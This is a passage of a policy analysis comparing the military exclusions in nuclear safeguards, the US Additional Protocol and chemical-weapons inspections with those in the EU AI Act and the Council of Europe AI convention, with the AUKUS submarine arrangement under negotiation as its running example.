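The IAEA must agree to the timing, procedures and reporting. Its agreement involves no "approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency does not need to know how the reactor works or where the submarine goes.

The clause is more than fifty years old, and the first arrangements under it are still being negotiated. Australia, which has no nuclear weapons, is to get nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, a 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. IAEA (2023) confirmed that Australia's version of the clause, Article 14, allows this if Australia makes an arrangement with the agency. The partners' own agreement, in force since January 2025, lets Britain and the United States transfer the nuclear material only once that arrangement is in place, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to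 the UN in Vienna. The mission reported in June 2026 that talks were continuing.

China objects and has repeatedly put the subject on the agenda of the IAEA's Board of Governors. It maintains that all member states should settle such arrangements. FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), a statement by the British foreign ministry, calls the agenda item politically motivated, defends each state's right to negotiate with the agency in confidence, and promises that the finished arrangement will go to the board "for appropriate action". That phrase leaves open whether the board could reject the arrangement.

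A critic in InDepthNews argues that the Australian and Brazilian cases will set a standard for every later applicant, and that the AUKUS partners at first claimed the authority to set it themselves. The argument is plausible because the next applicant, South Korea, has already appeared. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that South Korea held its first technical consultation on 8 October 2026 and that China raised the same objection at the agency's board in November. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate.

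The dispute is about who should agree on the terms. Both sides accept that a state must approach the IAEA before it takes fuel out of safeguards. No AI instrument contains a comparable requirement for governments.

### What carries over to AI

Nuclear accounting works because uranium can't be copied. A kilogram in a submarine is missing from the fuel plant, and inspectors look for material that nobody can account for. An army can take a copy of a model's weights and leave the original open to review. But nobody can report a "total quantity" of copies, and an inspector couldn't detect an unreported copy by measuring what is left.

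Copying also makes review riskier for the host, because an inspector who took the weights home would have the whole product. Nuclear safeguards partly address a similar problem by letting a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where the IAEA examines it without taking it away. A tester could in principle use a model on the host's machines without taking a copy.

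Training an AI model leaves fewer traces than enriching uranium. Swabs can pick up uranium particles long after a plant has closed, which is presumably one reason the United States bars sampling at its weapons sites. Chemical agents also persist, as the Syrian samples show. A training run uses a great deal of electricity while it lasts, but afterwards it leaves files, which the operator can delete, and chips that could have been used for something else, such as running a search engine. Some researchers propose that chips store periodic snapshots of the weights so that inspectors could later check a developer's account of the training. This would ease the worry about rivals only if a state could not train on other chips that keep no record.

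Managed access is partly unsuited to AI. A chemical plant can protect its secrets by covering its computers and logging them off, but an AI inspector needs to examine the program on the computer. A chemical inspector can also check only whether a listed substance is present. There is no agreed equivalent list for models, and the answer would be a matter of degree, like the pass rates that the British AI Security Institute publishes. A model that fails to help with a nerve agent in a hundred attempts may help in the next one if the user phrases the request better.

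Civilian use of the same model is a smaller obstacle to review than it seems. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have dealt with dual use from the start. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in printing inks but can also be made into mustard gas, so the convention subjects civilian plants to reporting and inspection. With AI, a tester can examine the commercial version without entering a classified building, so secrecy is a weak reason to exempt the original training from review and a much stronger reason to exempt whatever an agency adds.

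### What the precedents establish about exclusions

The arms-control provisions differ from those in the AI instruments mainly in what the reviewer learns when a state relies on them.

| Provision | Who decides that it applies | Does the reviewer find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 14 of nuclear safeguards | The state, but the IAEA must agree the procedure | Yes, including the quantity of material |
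| US Additional Protocol | The United States alone | Only in general terms, unless it asks for a site and the United States refuses |
| Managed access to suspected chemical sites | The host, in negotiation with the inspectors | Yes, on the spot |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | The supplier or ministry at first, and a court if the matter gets there | Only if it asks |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(2) | Each party | No duty to announce it |

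A state can therefore tell a reviewer that it is keeping a military secret without revealing the secret. The IAEA would learn how much fuel a navy had withdrawn, which is not trivial, but nothing about the submarine. Secrecy may justify barring foreign testers from a classified copy of a model, but it is a poor reason to let a supplier rely on the AI Act's exclusion without telling anyone. A government could answer that even the existence of some models is secret, and that may be true of a few.

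The American protocol also shows that an instrument can remain effective even with a self-judging exclusion, provided that its ordinary duties are substantial. Companies still file declarations and admit inspectors. The Council of Europe convention has no inspections that could continue despite its exclusion.

These cases do not show that a major power would open a military programme that no treaty restricts. The inspectors were checking limits or prohibitions that states had already accepted, and states have accepted none for frontier AI. The nuclear powers never accepted such limits on their weapons laboratories through the IAEA. Los Alamos would presumably stay closed to the agency's inspectors under the American protocol, just as Venado's copy of o3 is closed to the AI Office.
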